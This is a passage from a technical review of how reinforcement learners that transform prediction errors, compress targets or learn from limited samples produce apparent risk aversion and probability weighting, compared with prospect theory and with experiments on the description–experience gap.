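A designer can combine a power with different learning rates. The weight then becomes

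w(p) = p^(1/m) / [p^(1/m) + (k(1 − p))^(1/m)],

in which m sets the curvature and k moves the curve up or down. The table compares three settings with prospect theory's median curve for gains.

| Probability p | m = 2 | m = 0.5 | m = 2, k = 2 | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 0.0001 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| 0.10 | 0.250 | 0.012 | 0.191 | 0.186 |
| 0.25 | 0.366 | 0.100 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
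| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.414 | 0.421 |
| 0.75 | 0.634 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.988 | 0.680 | 0.712 |
| 0.99 | 0.909 | 0.9999 | 0.876 | 0.912 |

With m = 2 and k = 2, the learner squares its surprises and gives bad ones double weight. These two changes alone produce an inverted S close to the prospect theory curve, crossing the diagonal at 1/3 rather than 0.34. Shen and colleagues plot a function with these settings and report that it replicates the weighting curve for gains very well.

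The match is weaker for losses. A 10% chance of losing 10 points is equivalent to a 90% chance of winning 10 with 10 points subtracted from every outcome. By translation invariance, the learner values it at 6.8 − 10 = −3.2, whereas prospect theory's certainty equivalent is −1.34. Both are below the expected value of −1, but the learner's value is much further below it. Shen and colleagues also plot a function with m = 0.5, which underweights small probabilities, and liken the result to prospect theory's curve for losses. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates don't support that comparison, because their weighting curve for losses is also an inverted S.

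The size of the exponent also matters. It is above 1 here, whereas the exponents in prospect theory's utility function are below 1. If a modeller applies that utility function to the prediction error, with its exponent of 0.88 and its loss multiplier of 2.25, probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 get weights of 0.03, 0.28 and 0.83. The learner then underweights a small chance of winning, which people choosing between described gambles tend to overweight. Shen and colleagues fitted exponents mostly below 1 to the players of an investment game, so "consistent with prospect theory" in that study describes the shape of the function applied to the error and does not imply an inverted S in the weights.

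If the power for positive errors differs from the power for negative ones, the value is no longer proportional to the prize. For example, if the learner squares the size of negative errors and leaves positive ones unchanged, its value Q for a coin flip that pays x or nothing satisfies x − Q = Q². Prizes of 2, 6 and 20 points then have values of 1, 2 and 4. To an observer, this would look like a curved utility function, or like a weight for the 50% chance that falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as the prize grows.

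An exponential function of the error also mixes the two effects. Let f(δ) = (e^(λδ) − 1)/λ. The long-run value is

Q = (1/λ) ln[1 − p + p·e^(λx)],

which is the certainty equivalent of an expected-utility agent with exponential utility. With λ = −0.1, a 10% chance of 10 points is worth 0.65, and a 10% chance of 100 points is worth only 1.05. For this function, transforming the prediction error and transforming the outcome lead to the same choices between single lotteries, so those choices can't show which one the learner does.

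Researchers who borrow from physics call this quantity a free energy. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* reports that Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule has the same limiting behaviour as exponential utility. The two differ between the limits because the rule's unequal learning rates keep the value proportional to the prize. Ortega objects that the rule has no formal correspondence to free energies, and proposes a different rule that targets the Gaussian free energy, a certainty equivalent that depends on the mean and the variance.

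### When learning from transformed errors converges

In tasks with several steps, Shen and colleagues prove that a learner that transforms its prediction errors converges with probability 1 to a single set of Q-values. The conditions on exploration and learning rates are those of ordinary Q-learning. In addition, f must be strictly increasing and must reach the acceptance level somewhere, and its slope must stay within bounds. For any two different errors δ₁ and δ₂,

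ε ≤ [f(δ₁) − f(δ₂)] / (δ₁ − δ₂) ≤ L,

where ε and L are positive constants. The lower bound ensures that the learner always corrects a fixed share of an error, and the upper bound stops it from overcorrecting without limit.

The proof again uses a contraction. Each round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most 1 − b(1 − d)ε, where d is the discount factor and b is the smaller of 1/L and 1. If f is a straight line with slope 1, this factor is d, as in ordinary value iteration. For Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule with κ = 1/3, the slopes are 2/3 and 4/3, so with d = 0.9 the factor is 0.95. A largest error of 10 then takes up to 90 rounds to fall below 0.1, compared with 44 for the standard update.

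Pure powers violate the slope condition. For m = 2, the slope is zero at the origin and grows without limit away from it. For m = 0.5, it is infinite at the origin and falls towards zero away from it. A growing slope can make the Q-value overshoot. If a learner has m = 2, a learning rate of 0.2 and a starting value of 0, a win of 10 points raises its Q-value by 0.2 × 10² = 20, to twice the prize. If the next trial pays nothing, the error of −20 changes the Q-value by −80, to −60, and the swings get larger on later trials.

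Shen and colleagues change the power function for large prediction errors and for errors near zero. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, and the acceptance level is f(0) = 0, the correct Q-values lie between −R/(1 − d) and R/(1 − d). At the solution, no prediction error can then exceed 2R/(1 − d), which is 200 for R = 10 and d = 0.9, so replacing the power function with a straight line beyond that point leaves the solution unchanged. Near zero, they either replace the function with a short straight line through the origin or shift it slightly so that its slope stays finite. They describe both of these changes as heuristics.

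If the short line runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and m = 2, the 10% chance of 10 points is still worth 2.5, because the final errors of 7.5 and −2.5 lie outside the line. The weighting disappears for very small prizes. With a prize of 0.1 points, for example, all the errors lie on the line, so the learner values a 10% chance at the mean of 0.01 instead of 0.025. The guarantee is also weak in practice. The slopes of the repaired function run from 0.1 to 400, which gives a contraction factor of 0.999975 when d = 0.9. With that factor, an error of 10 is guaranteed to fall to 0.1 only after roughly 184,000 rounds.

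### A curve on the whole target

Some designers use a nonlinear function to make a neural network easier to train, with no interest in risk. Scores in Atari video games differ greatly in size, and large targets can destabilise learning. An earlier remedy limited each reward to between −1 and 1, but a bowling agent trained that way has no reason to prefer hitting ten pins to hitting one. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, compress the whole target instead:

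Q ← Q + a[h(r + d × h⁻¹(max Q′)) − Q].

Here max Q′ is the highest Q-value in the next state, and the inverse function h⁻¹ converts it back into points before the learner adds the reward. The paper uses h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1 + 0.01z for positive z and h(z) = −h(−z) for negative z.

Nothing follows the single lottery, so its Q-value approaches p·h(x), the same form as when the curve is applied to the reward. Under this h, the certainty equivalent is 0.53 points for a 10% chance of 10 points and 22 points for a 10% chance of 1,000 points. The designers compressed the values for another reason, but the agent is risk-averse because the learner averages those compressed values.

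Pohlen and colleagues prove that, with the compression, the Q-values converge to h(Q\*) when nothing in the environment is random. Since h is increasing, the best action stays the same. With random outcomes, they show that the update is a contraction if the discount factor is below a limit set by the slopes of h and its inverse, but the values it converges to may not be h(Q\*). For their h, that limit is 1/51, about 0.02, and their agent used a discount factor of 0.999. The agent beat the average human score on 40 of 42 games, but the proof doesn't establish how the agent learned to treat risk.

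van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, remove the risk aversion while keeping the compressed values. They use a logarithm, and the average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average, so a learner that averages in the compressed space underestimates random rewards. Their correction splits the update in two. The learner first converts its Q-value back into points and moves it a small fraction b of the way towards the target. It then compresses the result and moves the stored value towards that with a second learning rate.

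The correction works because a curve is almost straight over a short distance. If b is small, the value is adjusted only slightly before it is compressed, so the compressed value changes nearly in proportion to the ordinary prediction error. A 10% chance of 10 points has an expected value of 1 point. With the function ln(z + 1), its long-run value converted back into points is 0.27 when b = 1 (no correction), 0.81 when b = 0.1 and 0.98 when b = 0.01.

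van Seijen and colleagues prove convergence to the ordinary Q\* if b goes to zero and the product of the two learning rates meets the usual conditions. To handle negative rewards, they learn the gains and the losses as two separate positive quantities and subtract one from the other. In their Atari experiments they kept b fixed at 0.1, so some underestimation of random rewards could remain.

### A curve on future value

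In *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, Borkar and Chandak (2021) apply an S-shaped curve to the value of what follows but not to the immediate reward. They do not convert the next Q-value back into points before applying the curve, so its effect compounds at every step. A single lottery would be unaffected because nothing follows it. In longer tasks, the learned values can depend on the initial Q-values.

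Take a task with one state, one action and a reward of 2 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.8. The ordinary value is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. Suppose the curve S turns future values well below 5 into almost 0 and values well above 5 into almost 10. The Q-value must satisfy

Q = 2 + 0.8 × S(Q).

Both Q = 2 and Q = 10 do so almost exactly. A learner that starts at 0 gives future value little weight and settles near 2, while one that starts at 8 settles near 10. More experience of the same rewards does not make their values converge. The long-run value in such a task therefore depends on the starting value as well as on rewards and probabilities, so no single pair of utility and weighting curves describes both learners.

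Borkar and Chandak prove that the learning process they analyse settles at an equilibrium from all but exceptional starting values. There is a highest equilibrium, in which every Q-value is at least as large as in any other, and a lowest one. If the slope of the curve stays below 1/d everywhere (1.25 for d = 0.8), the two are the same and the starting point doesn't affect where learning settles. A steeper curve can have several equilibria but doesn't always. In randomly generated tasks, their simulations reached only the highest or the lowest, but they also constructed a task with four states, two actions and a very steep curve that had four stable equilibria.

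They find similar behaviour when the S-shaped curve acts on the whole target without an inverse. They mention applying the curve to the prediction error instead, but do not pursue it because the update then no longer mixes the old estimate with a new one. Shen and colleagues proved that this version has a single solution. Raising a Q-value always lowers its own prediction error by more than it can raise the discounted value of what follows, so a steep slope doesn't create a second equilibrium.

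### Risk over several steps

Unlike the standard learner, a learner that transforms its prediction errors values a 10% chance differently when it is split into a 20% chance followed by a 50% chance. With k = 2 and no discounting, the learner values a 10% chance of 10 points at 0.53 in one step. In two steps, it first values the 50% chance at 3.33, then multiplies that by a weight of 0.111 for the 20% chance of reaching it, which gives a value of 0.37.

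The difference grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent wins 10 points only if it survives ten steps, with a 90% chance of surviving each. The expected value is 3.5. A learner with k = 2 would value the same overall chance at 2.1 if a single draw decided the outcome, but at 1.3 if ten steps did. With m = 2 and equal learning rates, the values are 4.2 and 0.56, so the learner overweights the chance in a single draw and severely underweights it over ten steps. Dividing the same task into shorter steps can therefore change how cautious the agent is.

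Shen and colleagues explicitly use this step-by-step valuation as their objective. At each step, the learner replaces the uncertain future with one risk-adjusted number, then uses that number to value the step before. Economists call preferences with this structure recursive. They generally differ from preferences based on the sum of the utilities of separate payments and from those based on the utility of the total.

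Suppose two games each have two steps and no discounting. In the first game, a coin flip decides whether the player gets 8 points at both steps or nothing at either. In the second, a coin flip decides which step gives her 8 points, and the other gives nothing. Both games have an expected total of 8, but the second always gives 8.

With a square root on each reward, both games have a total utility of 0.5 × √8 + 0.5 × √8 = 2.83, so the learner is indifferent between a gamble and a sure total. With a square root on the total, the first game has a utility of 0.5 × √16 = 2, which makes it worth a sure 4 points, and the second is worth 8. A square root on the whole target, with its inverse, also gives 4 and 8, as long as the state after the first step shows what is still to come. Under the same condition, a learner with k = 2 values the games at 5.33 and 8.

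Applying a nonlinear function to the whole target can lead to different choices than applying it to the total reward. Suppose the player gets 9 points for sure at the first step and then faces a coin flip for 16 points or nothing. An agent with a square root on the total would be indifferent between the flip and a sure 7 points, because √(9 + 7) = 4 is the average of √9 and √25. An agent with a square root on each reward, or on the whole target, would be indifferent between the flip and a sure 4 points, because it ignores the 9 points it already has when it values the flip.

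Transforming the prediction error, unlike applying a curve to the reward, doesn't change choices that involve no risk, because the ordinary Q-values make every error zero in an environment without randomness. The table gives the long-run Q-value of the single lottery for each of the four placements, using an acceptance level of 0 for the placements that act on the error.

| Where the function acts | Long-run Q-value | Utility | Probability weighting | Certainty equivalent of a 10% chance of 10 | Can change choices without risk |
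|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | p·u(x) | Follows u | Linear | 0.1 (square root) | Yes |
| Prediction error, with different learning rates | px / [p + k(1 − p)] | Linear | Below the diagonal if k > 1, above it if k < 1 | 0.53 (k = 2) | No |
| Prediction error, raised to the power m | x·p^(1/m) / [p^(1/m) + (1 − p)^(1/m)] | Linear | Inverted S if m > 1, S if m < 1 | 2.5 (m = 2), 0.12 (m = 0.5) | No |
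| Whole target, with the inverse on later value | p·h(x) | Follows h | Linear | 0.1 (square root), 1 with the full correction for random outcomes | No |

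## Simulations: how limited experience bends a linear learner's choices

With the standard update, a learner's Q-value for each option tends towards the option's expected value over many trials, but researchers often observe choices after only a few. At that point, the Q-value still depends on which outcomes came up, in what order, and whether the learner kept trying the option. Fitting prospect theory to these choices can therefore produce curved utility and probability weighting functions even though the learner uses no curved functions.

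### Too few draws

Suppose a learner draws seven times from a lottery that pays 10 points with probability 10%, and takes the average result as its Q-value. The chance of no wins is 0.9^7, or 48%, which gives a Q-value of 0. One win (37%) gives 1.43, and two or more (15%) give at least 2.86. The average over many learners is 1, but no single learner has that Q-value. A greedy learner, which always takes the option with the higher Q-value, would choose the lottery over a sure half point only 52% of the time, although the lottery's expected value is twice as high.

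Rarer outcomes bias the choices more. If the chance of winning is 5%, 70% of seven-draw samples contain no win, so most learners prefer any sure amount to the lottery, however small. If the chance is 95%, 70% of samples contain only wins, so most learners prefer the lottery to any sure amount below 10 points. If an observer defines the certainty equivalent as the sure amount at which choices split evenly, they would find a weight of 0 for the 5% chance and 1 for the 95% chance. These weights are too low for the small probability and too high for the large one, the opposite of prospect theory's inverted S.

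An observer who knows what each learner saw can remove this distortion by replacing the true probability with the proportion of wins in that learner's sample. If a learner sees one win in seven draws, it values the lottery at 10 × 1/7, so a fit to the experienced proportions gives w(p) = p. The correction works only if the learner weights every draw equally.

### Recent outcomes and first outcomes

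A constant learning rate gives more weight to recent draws. For example, a learner with a rate of 0.5 might choose between a 10% chance of 10 points and a sure 1, seeing the lottery's outcome on every trial, whichever option it picks. A win raises the lottery's Q-value to at least 5 and each loss then halves it, so after four losses in a row it is always below 1. The Q-value averages 1 in the long run, but it is above 1 on only 27% of trials, and a greedy learner takes the sure point on the rest. The same learner takes the lottery 73% of the time when the choice is between a 90% chance of 10 points and a sure 9. In both cases it underweights the rare outcome, however much experience it has.

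Using experienced proportions doesn't help either. Suppose two learners with a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting Q-value of 0 each see one win in seven draws. The first learner's win comes last, which leaves a Q-value of 3, and the second's comes first, which leaves a Q-value of 0.35. The observer would enter a probability of 0.143 for both and conclude that the first learner overweights it and the second almost ignores it.

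Starting values can bend the curve the other way. Suppose a learner starts every lottery at 5 points, halfway between the prize and nothing, and has a learning rate of 0.1. After ten draws from each lottery, it chooses between the lottery and stated sure amounts. On average, its Q-values for lotteries with a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning are then 2.4, 5 and 7.6. An observer would see an inverted S much like prospect theory's, although the learner's Q-values have only moved partway from the starting value to the expected values.

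The first outcome can also have a lasting effect, which psychologists call outcome primacy. Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein reported in 2013 that a standard learning model reproduces the large effect of first experience on people's choices if the first outcome replaces the starting value, but not if all options keep the same starting value. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the first draw wins 10 points, a learner that replaces its starting value with that win needs 22 losses in a row before it values the lottery below 1 point. A learner that starts at 0 and updates as usual needs only one loss. The first draw from a 10% lottery is a loss nine times out of ten, so outcome primacy mostly makes learners undervalue rare prizes.

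### Options the learner stops trying

So far the number of draws hasn't depended on the results, but a learner that makes its own choices stops sampling options with low estimated values. For example, suppose a greedy learner has a learning rate of 1, so its Q-value for an option equals the latest reward from that option. It chooses between a sure 1 point and a lottery that pays 0 or 2 points with equal probability, and it starts with the lottery. It keeps choosing the lottery until it gets a 0, then switches permanently to the sure point, because the lottery's Q-value changes only when the lottery is chosen. On average the learner tries the lottery twice, and after five tries only 1 learner in 32 is still choosing it. Choices made after the switch would look extremely risk-averse, even if the sure option paid only 0.01 points.

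Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect and offer it as an alternative to treating risk aversion as a trait of people and organisations. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (Denrell, 2007) develops the theory and shows that a risk-neutral learner can come to prefer a sure thing to a symmetric gamble of equal expected value, even if it follows an optimal learning policy.

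The effect can reverse if the gamble usually pays slightly more than the sure amount and occasionally much less. A greedy learner with a learning rate of 1 that chooses between a 90% chance of 10 points and a sure 9 has a 59% chance of still choosing the lottery after five tries, so for a while it looks risk-seeking. In Denrell's model, learners also take more risks when they see the payoffs of options they rejected. If the learner in the earlier example, where the lottery could pay 2, saw what the lottery would have paid, it would return to the lottery after every 2 and choose it half the time.

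Occasional exploration doesn't always remove the bias. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, study ε-greedy, a common algorithm that usually takes the option with the highest average reward so far and, with a small probability ε, picks at random. One option always gives a reward of 0, and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. They let ε shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the algorithm never stops trying either option, so both averages converge to the correct value of 0. They prove that the probability of choosing the safe option still approaches 1.

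The proof follows the running total of the risky option's rewards. When the total is positive, the algorithm keeps choosing the risky option, so the total changes on almost every trial, but when it is negative, it changes only when the algorithm explores. The total therefore falls below zero soon after becoming positive but takes a long time to become positive again, so it is nearly always negative. The learned value approaches the true value, yet the algorithm almost always takes the safe option because the remaining error is nearly always negative.

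If the risky option is strictly better, the algorithm eventually learns to choose it. But in simulations with a risky option worth 0.1 on average, it preferred the safe option for a long time. Haupt and Narayanan worry that such an algorithm, used in lending, could keep rejecting applicants whose repayment is hard to predict, even if they are slightly better risks.

They also found two ways to correct the bias. The first divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the algorithm chose that option. This gives more weight to rewards from options the algorithm was unlikely to choose, just enough that the total varies equally fast above and below zero. The algorithm becomes risk-neutral in this two-option problem if it explores enough, but in their simulations it did not stay risk-neutral when a third option was added. Dividing by the probability itself, the usual way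 to get an unbiased estimate, made the algorithm risk-seeking because the total then varies faster below zero. The second correction adds a bonus to options with few trials, which restores risk neutrality for any number of equally good options if the bonus is large enough.

Selective sampling can bias a learner's estimate of an option even if the learner never abandons it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner that takes two draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It takes ten more draws if the first two average above 0, and one more if they don't. The overall average then has a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with a negative estimate. On average, a first average of 1 falls to 1/6 after ten more draws, while a first average of −1 rises only to −2/3 after one more. With a standard deviation of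 5, the mean is −0.705, so the bias is larger for more variable options.

Denrell proves that a learner's average is too low for any payoff distribution, as long as the learner draws more after better results. The same holds for a learner with a constant learning rate whose estimate starts at the true value. Bayesian learners, who allow for sample size, are right on average across the options they might face. But if payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most of their estimates end up below the prior mean, while a minority end up far enough above it to balance the rest. The bias fades as the number of draws grows.

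### Noisy options that look best

Maximisation bias has the opposite effect, making a learner favour noisy options. The highest of several noisy estimates is on average higher than the true value of the best option. Suppose a door leads to a room with four buttons, each paying 0 or 2 points with equal probability, and a learner with a learning rate of 1 has pressed each button once. Every button is worth 1 point on average, but the chance that at least one of them paid 2 is 15/16, so the highest Q-value averages 1.875. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the room to update the value of the door. Without discounting, the learner would tend to prefer the door to a sure 1.5 points. If every button paid exactly 1 point, the learner would take the sure 1.5 points.

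This bias shrinks with experience if the learner averages all past rewards, but not if it uses a constant learning rate. If the learner keeps trying all four buttons with a rate of 0.1, its highest Q-value remains about 0.24 points too high. In this example, the learner could remove the excess by keeping a second, independent set of Q-values and using it to value the button that ranks highest in the first set.

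The hot stove effect and maximisation bias can occur in the same learner. In a single choice between a lottery and a sure amount, the update doesn't include a maximum over later values, so selective sampling is the stronger influence. In longer tasks, the learner corrects its estimate of an overrated button by pressing it again, but it avoids an underrated button and so doesn't correct that error.

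### Fitting prospect theory to simulated learners

Haines, Kvam and Turner (2023), in *Explaining the description-experience gap in risky decision-making*, tested what happens when an observer ignores learning. Their simulated agents were nonlinear, with an average utility exponent α of 0.88, loss multiplier λ of 2.25 and weighting parameter γ of 0.65, close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for people. The weighting function was p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ], a symmetric version of the one in prospect theory. With γ at 0.65, it gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19. Each agent kept the same three parameters for described and experienced options, so any difference between the two in the fitted parameters would come from learning.

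The agents applied these functions directly to the stated probabilities of described options, but first had to learn the probabilities of experienced options. They usually gave an outcome a probability of 0.5 when they first saw it, and outcomes they never saw stayed at 0. After each draw, they moved the probability of the observed outcome towards 1 and that of the other outcome towards 0. The learning rate was A+ if the draw was better than the option's current value and A− if it was worse. For a lottery with one prize, the learned probability therefore follows, on average, the same curve as the weights of a Q-value learner with unequal learning rates. Finally, the agents applied their weighting and utility functions and chose by softmax.

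The tasks were 114 pairs of gambles that Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig had used with people in 2016. In 19 pairs one option was certain, and in the other 95 both were risky. Haines and colleagues combined three values of A+ (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) with ten values of A− from 0.05 to 0.95, and let the agents take either 19 or 99 draws before choosing. Combining these settings with the two types of pair gave 120 conditions, each with 100 simulated participants. They then fitted prospect theory to the choices in the usual way, using the proportion of draws in which each outcome appeared as its probability.

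The fit was accurate for described choices but distorted for experienced ones. When both learning rates were about 0.5, the agents took 19 draws and one option was certain, the estimate of γ was close to 1, although the true value was 0.65. An observer would conclude that the agents weight experienced probabilities linearly, giving a 10% chance a weight of 0.10, when the true weighting function gives it nearly twice that. With the same learning rates but two risky options, the fit still showed overweighting of rare events.

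The direction of the error also changed with the number of draws. When one option was certain and the agents took 19 draws, faster learning from good surprises raised the estimate of γ and faster learning from bad ones lowered it. With 99 draws, the pattern reversed. When both options were risky and the agents took 99 draws, the estimates were accurate only if the two learning rates were equal.

For experienced options, the fit also consistently underestimated α, which made utility look more curved than it was. The error was largest when both learning rates were below 0.25. The fit generally underestimated λ too. The agents' true λ averaged 2.25, but with two risky options the estimate often fell below 1, which would mean that they cared less about losses than about gains.

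A learner with equal learning rates and all three parameters set to 1 is a special case of this model, and Haines and colleagues point out that it makes the same choices as one that updates towards the average reward. They did not report a separate simulation of that case, so their figures do not measure how much curvature a fit would find in a fully linear learner. The error would still come from the observer's assumption that the learner remembers every draw equally well. The two learners who each saw one win in seven draws show how wrong that assumption can be for a linear learner.

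To test whether people learn the way the simulation assumes, Haines and colleagues refitted the data from Kellen and colleagues' 104 participants, who took an average of 21 draws per choice. The model with unequal learning rates and one set of curves for both description and experience had better estimated predictive accuracy than every version of prospect theory they tried, including the most flexible, which had 12 parameters per person and let all the curves differ between description and experience. One form of a rival model based on fading memories also beat every version of prospect theory, but it did worse than the model with unequal learning rates.

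The fitted learning rates were 0.19–0.25 for good surprises and 0.35–0.45 for bad ones, and γ was 0.62–0.72. At the midpoints of these ranges, an agent would eventually estimate a 10% chance at about 6% and then give it a weight of about 0.13, so the underestimation and the overweighting partly cancel out. For a 90% chance, both distortions lower the weight, to about 0.75. The model takes each person's draws as given and does not explain when people stop sampling, so it leaves out the hot stove effect.

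### A curved reward that looks like unequal learning rates

The fitted learning rates could themselves be a product of the wrong model. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, simulated agents that had a single learning rate but transformed each reward R before learning from it:

U(R) = R² / (s² + R²).

This function, called divisive normalisation, is steep for moderate rewards and levels off for large ones. The constant s sets where it starts to level off. Like any function applied to the reward, it leaves probability weighting linear.

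The agents chose between a sure 20 points and an even chance of 0 or 40. With s = 20, the sure option has a value of 0.5 and the gamble 0.4, so the agent is risk-averse. With s = 60, the values are 0.10 and 0.15, so the agent is risk-seeking. The values are equal at s = 28. Louie simulated 50 agents with values of s between 10 and 80 for 1,000 trials each and fitted a model with linear rewards and separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The model matched the behaviour closely. In the fitted model, risk aversion came from faster learning from bad surprises and risk seeking from faster learning from good ones, although every simulated agent had a learning rate of 0.1 for both.

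As with the square-root learner earlier, a single gamble isn't enough to distinguish a curved reward from unequal learning rates. The agent with s = 20 and a linear learner whose rate for bad surprises is 1.45 times its rate for good ones both have a certainty equivalent of 16.3 points for this gamble.

Changing the size of the prizes would distinguish normalised rewards from unequal learning rates. Louie predicts that agents with normalised rewards become more risk-averse as outcomes get larger. If all payoffs are five times as large, the agent with s = 60 values the sure prize, now 100 points, at 0.74 and the gamble at 0.46, so it switches from risk seeking to risk aversion. A linear learner with unequal rates would keep the same preference, because its certainty equivalents grow in proportion to the prizes. An experimenter should mix large and small prizes within a session, because Louie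 also allows s to adapt to recent rewards, and an agent that had fully adapted to larger prizes would show no change in preference.

Choices without risk can also help distinguish a linear learner from one with curved utility. An agent with s = 20 easily distinguishes a sure 20 (value 0.50) from a sure 30 (0.69), but hardly distinguishes 120 (0.973) from 130 (0.977), so under softmax its choices in the second pair would be close to random. A linear learner would choose the larger amount equally often in both pairs.

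Another option is to let the rewards change during the task. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* notes that studying asymmetric learning requires such a task, so that subjects have to keep updating their expectations. Suppose a button's sure payoff rises from 10 to 20 points and later falls back. A learner with rates of 0.1 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones needs about seven trials to cover half the rise and about three to cover half the fall. An agent with a curved reward and one learning rate needs the same number of trials for both.

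### From a sufficient mechanism to the actual one

A simulation can show that a mechanism can produce a pattern of choice, but not that a person or a trained network uses that mechanism. Small samples, recency and selective sampling can each make a learner underweight a rare prize, as people often do when they learn from experience. Experiments can separate these explanations by removing one cause at a time. Showing every participant the same long series of outcomes removes selective sampling and most of the sampling error but leaves recency. Changing only the order of the outcomes should affect a learner with a constant learning rate but not one that averages all its draws.

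A simple fading memory also fails to reproduce the timing of people's choices. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a "wavy recency effect" that Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev found in people in 2015. For a few trials after a rare event, people choose as if it mattered less, with a low point about three trials later. The event's influence then grows, peaks 12 to 15 trials after the event, and declines again. In a learner with a constant learning rate, a rare win has its largest effect on the very next choice, and the effect shrinks with every later draw. Such a learner could choose the lottery as often as people do overall, but at different times.

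## Experiments with people who learn from outcomes

Since the early 2000s, psychologists have compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learn the same odds from outcomes. They call a systematic difference between the two groups' choices the description–experience gap. If people learned like the simple Q-value learner, enough experience would bring their choices close to expected value, and prospect theory's inverted-S probability weighting would appear only in choices from description.

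### Free sampling, partial feedback and full feedback

Most of these experiments show two unmarked buttons on a screen. Each press draws an outcome from the lottery or sure amount behind the button. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) describes three designs.

In free sampling, a person presses the buttons as often as she likes to see their outcomes, then makes one choice that counts. This is easy to compare with a choice from description, which is also a single decision. She also has no reason to avoid a button after bad luck, because the outcomes she sees while sampling don't count. But she decides when to stop, and most people stop early. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual number at 11 to 19 draws per problem, or 5 to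 10 per option.

With partial feedback, every button press earns or loses money, and the person sees only the outcome of the button she pressed. Reinforcement learners are ordinarily in this situation, and it allows the hot stove effect, in which a learner abandons an option after early bad luck. With full feedback, she also sees what the other button would have paid. She then sees the same number of outcomes from each button whatever she chooses, which removes selective sampling.

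None of these designs guarantees that the outcomes a person sees match the true odds. To guarantee a match, the experimenter has to fix the outcomes in advance.

### The original gap

Barron and Erev (2003) found the difference with partial feedback, in *Small Feedback-Based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-Based Decisions*. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) found it with free sampling, in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. Both teams concluded that people who learn from outcomes choose as if rare events mattered less than their probabilities warrant. The teams attributed this to people relying on small samples of outcomes and giving recent outcomes more weight.

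*Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011) describes a problem from the 2004 study, a choice between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. Under prospect theory's median curves, the lottery is worth $2.27, although its expected value is $3.20. People who had sampled the options chose the lottery much more often than people who had read the odds. When the same amounts were losses, the people who had sampled chose the lottery much less often than those who had read the odds.

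In both versions, experience moved choices towards the option with the better expected value. This doesn't show that people weighted the probabilities linearly, because someone who completely ignored the rare outcome, a 20% chance of a zero payoff, would make the same choices.

Hertwig and Wulff discuss a choice that distinguishes the two explanations. People choose between losing 3 for sure and a 10% chance of losing 32, an expected loss of 3.2. An agent with linear utility and weighting takes the sure loss. Most people who read the odds also take the sure loss, but for a different reason. Under prospect theory's median curves, the gamble is as bad as losing 4.3 for sure. Most people who learn from outcomes take the gamble.

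As in the earlier simulations, a linear learner could produce that result because its samples are small. It has a 59% chance of never seeing the loss in five draws.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined the studies in 2018, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. Hertwig and Wulff give the average gaps, in percentage points:

| Design | One risky and one safe option | Two risky options |
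|---|---|---|
| Free sampling | 18.7 | 7 |
| Partial feedback | 22.7 | 7.9 |

With a gap of 18.7 points, for example, 40% of readers but about 59% of samplers would choose as if they underweighted the rare event. The gap may be larger when one option is safe because people who sample cannot know that it is safe. Someone who has seen a button pay $3 ten times may still suspect that it sometimes pays something else, whereas someone who has read its description knows that it always pays $3.

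### When everyone sees the true odds

The 2018 review and an earlier study by Fox and Hadar, both cited in *Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020), attribute the gap mainly to sampling error. It doesn't seem to be the only source, since Nie and colleagues point to several studies in which the gap remained after the experimenters had excluded sampling error.

Aydogan and Gao show how free sampling can mislead an observer even if experience leaves the weighting curve unchanged. Suppose everyone draws five times from a lottery with a 10% chance of a prize. Half never see the prize, and the other half see it once, which gives them an experienced probability of 20%. With prospect theory's median curve, their weights are 0 and 0.26, an average of 0.13. People with the same curve who read that the chance is 10% would give it a weight of 0.186, so the observer could mistake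 the gap for a difference in how the two groups weight probabilities.

To prevent this, Aydogan and Gao put each lottery in a virtual urn of 20 balls. People in the sampling group had to draw every ball without replacement before choosing, so an outcome with a 5% chance came up exactly once in 20 draws. People in the description group saw the contents of the urn. The analysis covered 88 students, 43 in the sampling group and 45 in the description group.

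The experiment also separated utility from probability weighting. In the first stage, each person saw described lotteries, and a computer searched for an amount x₁ that made her indifferent between two of them. One lottery gave a 33% chance of €x₁ and otherwise €9, and the other gave a 33% chance of €24 and otherwise €17. With w as the weight of the 33% chance, indifference means that

w × [v(x₁) − v(24)] = (1 − w) × [v(17) − v(9)].

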